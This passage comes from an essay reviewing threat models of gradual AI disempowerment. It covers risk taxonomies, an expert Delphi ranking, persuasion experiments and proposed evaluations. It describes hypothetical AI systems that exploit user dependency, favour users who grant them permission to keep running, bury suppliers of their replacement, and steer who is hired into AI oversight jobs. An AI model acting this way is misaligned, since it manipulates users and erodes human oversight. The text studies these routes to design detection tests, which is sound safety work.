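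Some of these marks are debatable, but dependency has clearly not been overlooked. It also appears in general lists of AI risks. Grey and Segerie include overdependence and "enfeeblement", in which people lose abilities because AI does their thinking for them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) cites an earlier list in which overreliance is one of three broad pathways to catastrophe. The AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 documented risks into 24 types, has separate entries for overreliance and for loss of human agency.

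Most of these lists leave out AI systems that deliberately use dependency. The Repository's entry on overreliance warns that malicious humans could exploit people's trust in AI, and Grey and Segerie explain that enfeeblement and similar risks don't require any AI system to behave badly. This gap may be partly due to how researchers divide up the subject. Chin prefers "risk modelling" to "threat modelling", because a threat implies an attacker and many AI risks have none. That is sensible, but it tends to class dependency as a risk without an attacker, separate from power-seeking. Few people then ask what a power-seeking system would do with users who depended on it. *AI 2027* and the Mercatus essay do, but neither examines when an AI could withhold its help without people switching to another.

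The larger gap is selection. The models that make it central describe selection among companies, and in none of the seven does an AI system influence who gets the jobs with authority over AI. Few of the models also have an AI steer people through someone they follow. The helper in Yudkowsky's scenario just mixes vials, and only the champions in the Mercatus essay seem likely to get others to follow them.

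### Scenarios without opposition

Jedlička raises a different objection to gradual scenarios, which is that people in them barely resist. The accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh include plenty of feedback, but all of it makes matters worse. Jedlička thinks this ignores what is known about how societies react to new technology. He uses the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people still decide whether to go through.

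Their decision depends on what they believe as well as what the technology does. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a political upheaval before such AI exists. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". He lists several mechanisms that could redirect a gradual scenario, including protest movements and countermovements, countries adopting AI at different speeds, attachment to AI, and reactance, which is people's tendency to resist perceived restrictions on their freedom.

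Kulveit and colleagues could reply that opposition needs leverage, and that their central claim is that people lose it. Workers achieve nothing by striking if nobody needs their work. This is a good reply for the late stages of their scenario, but it is much less convincing for the early ones, when most people still have jobs and votes they could use to resist.

The animal cases show some of the missing mechanisms. Pest control often produces feedback that works against the controller, such as resistance to poison, and hungry cattle stopped responding to their collars. A gradual scenario would be more believable if it specified the equivalent points at which people would stop cooperating.

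Other cases suggest why opposition might never form, since selection is hard to notice and dependency gives people reason to defend a system they distrust. But animals don't organize politically or campaign in public, so they can't show how a protest movement would develop. The Highland tenants who drove out the sheep and the fishermen who put goats back on the Galápagos are better evidence of that. Attachment can even lead people to protest on an AI's behalf, as when users defended GPT-4o.

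### How experts rank the loss of human agency

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare the Repository's 24 types of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm expected by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", covered harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

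Dangerous AI capabilities ranked first for severity, followed by competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Loss of human agency was not in the top five. All the experts also picked the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks led that list with 26.8%, and loss of human agency was again outside the top five. Overreliance ranked eighth on that list but twentieth for severity.

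These rankings are weak evidence that the routes don't matter. Five years is a short time for a gradual loss of influence. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, such as deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy, but not dependence or the loss of choice. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have found it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the catastrophic level than a slow social change doing so. The experts were also specialists in AI risk, who tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do.

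One expert wrote that they chose loss of agency as a top concern because people would neglect it, while the best chance to prevent the worst outcomes might fall within the next five years. This expert expected society to depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could switch them off to find out what had gone wrong, and compared releasing them to releasing "a virus or invasive species". Another put the chance of catastrophe from loss of agency at 10% under present practices and 5% with sensible precautions, reasoning that cheap safeguards seldom address gradual disempowerment. These are two people's opinions, but they show that at least some specialists already think about AI in ecological terms.

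### What persuasion experiments measure

Researchers have measured persuasion far more thoroughly than any of the five routes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. A model argued for one side, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale. The conversations averaged about nine minutes. Talking with GPT-4o changed people's minds about 40% more than reading a short message it had written, and over a third of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

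Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than a point. Training models to persuade increased their effect by as much as 51%, and giving them better instructions increased it by as much as 27%. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked best, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A version optimised for persuasion shifted people's opinions by about 16 points, and nearly a third of its claims were inaccurate.

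*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2025) found smaller but still notable effects before real elections. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations moved opposing voters in Canada and Poland by about ten points. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, also examined what people did afterwards. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict whether it succeeded.

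Together these experiments leave little doubt that AI can change people's minds. But the participants didn't rely on the model for anything, and when the conversation ended they went back to their usual sources of information. A model could score badly on such a test of persuasion and still have a great deal of control over people who let it run their calendar or choose among their job applicants.

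### What laboratories test for

Many AI companies publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities they will test for and how they will respond if they find them. According to Chin, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports consensus on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also names harmful manipulation and loss of control.

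Companies have disagreed about whether to track AI's influence on people. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities its framework tracks, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. None of these lists had a separate entry for dependency, control of people's options or selection of people.

Some tests outside the frameworks come closer to covering these routes. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, and estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark by Esben Kran and colleagues, tests whether chatbots favour their developer's products or pose as friends to keep users talking. HumanAgencyBench, by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues (2025), tests, among other things, whether an assistant leaves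 important decisions to the user and encourages learning.

New York City regulates one kind of selection by requiring employers to have automated hiring tools audited every year for bias by race and sex. The audits are useful, but they wouldn't reveal a preference for applicants who trust AI.

Nearly all of these tests examine one model or tool at a time. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every model passed, because it would result from many organisations replacing people for ordinary business reasons. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, similarly suggests that some risks may call for labour protections and competition policy as well as guardrails on models. A test of this threat model would have to follow institutions over several years and check, for example, whether they still respond when workers strike or customers complain.

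### Observations that would count for or against each route

Words such as "steering" and "dependency" could describe almost anything that happens. A threat model that used them that loosely would be useless, because no evidence could count against it. So each route needs a test that an AI system could pass or fail.

To test for environment design, researchers could ask an AI agent to list suppliers for a company. In half the trials, one supplier's product would replace the agent. If the agent left that supplier out or put it at the bottom only in those trials, this would be evidence that the agent arranges options to suit a goal of its own. If the lists stayed the same across many trials, this would count against the route, at least for that agent. The agent might recognise the test and behave better than usual, so researchers would also want to compare lists from its real work before and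 after it learned of its replacement.

An experiment could test steering through intermediaries by giving an agent a harmless goal, such as getting a group of people to choose a particular meeting place, and letting it talk to only a few of them. The results would support this route if the agent learned to approach the members whom others copy, and people it had never contacted then changed their choice. They would count against it if the agent influenced only the people it talked to, as might happen in a group with good reasons to disagree.

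To test for dependency, researchers could let an agent decide how much effort to put into helping each user, then give it a reason to want something from them, such as permission to keep running. It would be a warning sign if the agent gave better help to users who agreed. If it helped everyone equally, even when favouritism would get it what it wanted, that would be evidence against deliberate use of dependency. Ordinary reliance on the agent would not be evidence either way.

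Selection is probably the easiest route to test. Researchers could have an AI system rank thousands of pairs of job applications that differ only in whether the applicant has argued for stricter control of AI. Half the pairs would be for jobs overseeing AI and half for jobs unrelated to it. It would be alarming if the system ranked advocates of stricter control lower only for the oversight jobs. A general preference for applicants who like AI would be less alarming, though over time it could fill an oversight office with the same kind of people.

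Suppression is the hardest to test safely. Researchers could have AI agents run a simulated economy in which households and automated factories share water and electricity, and in which households can complain. Unintended suppression would be present if output rose while some households got less than they needed and their complaints changed nothing. If the agents restored the households' share without being told to, or if simulated regulators could always make them do so, that would count against unintended suppression. Outside the simulation, researchers could track how much water and electricity people near large data centres can still afford, and whether local objections ever change a company's plans.
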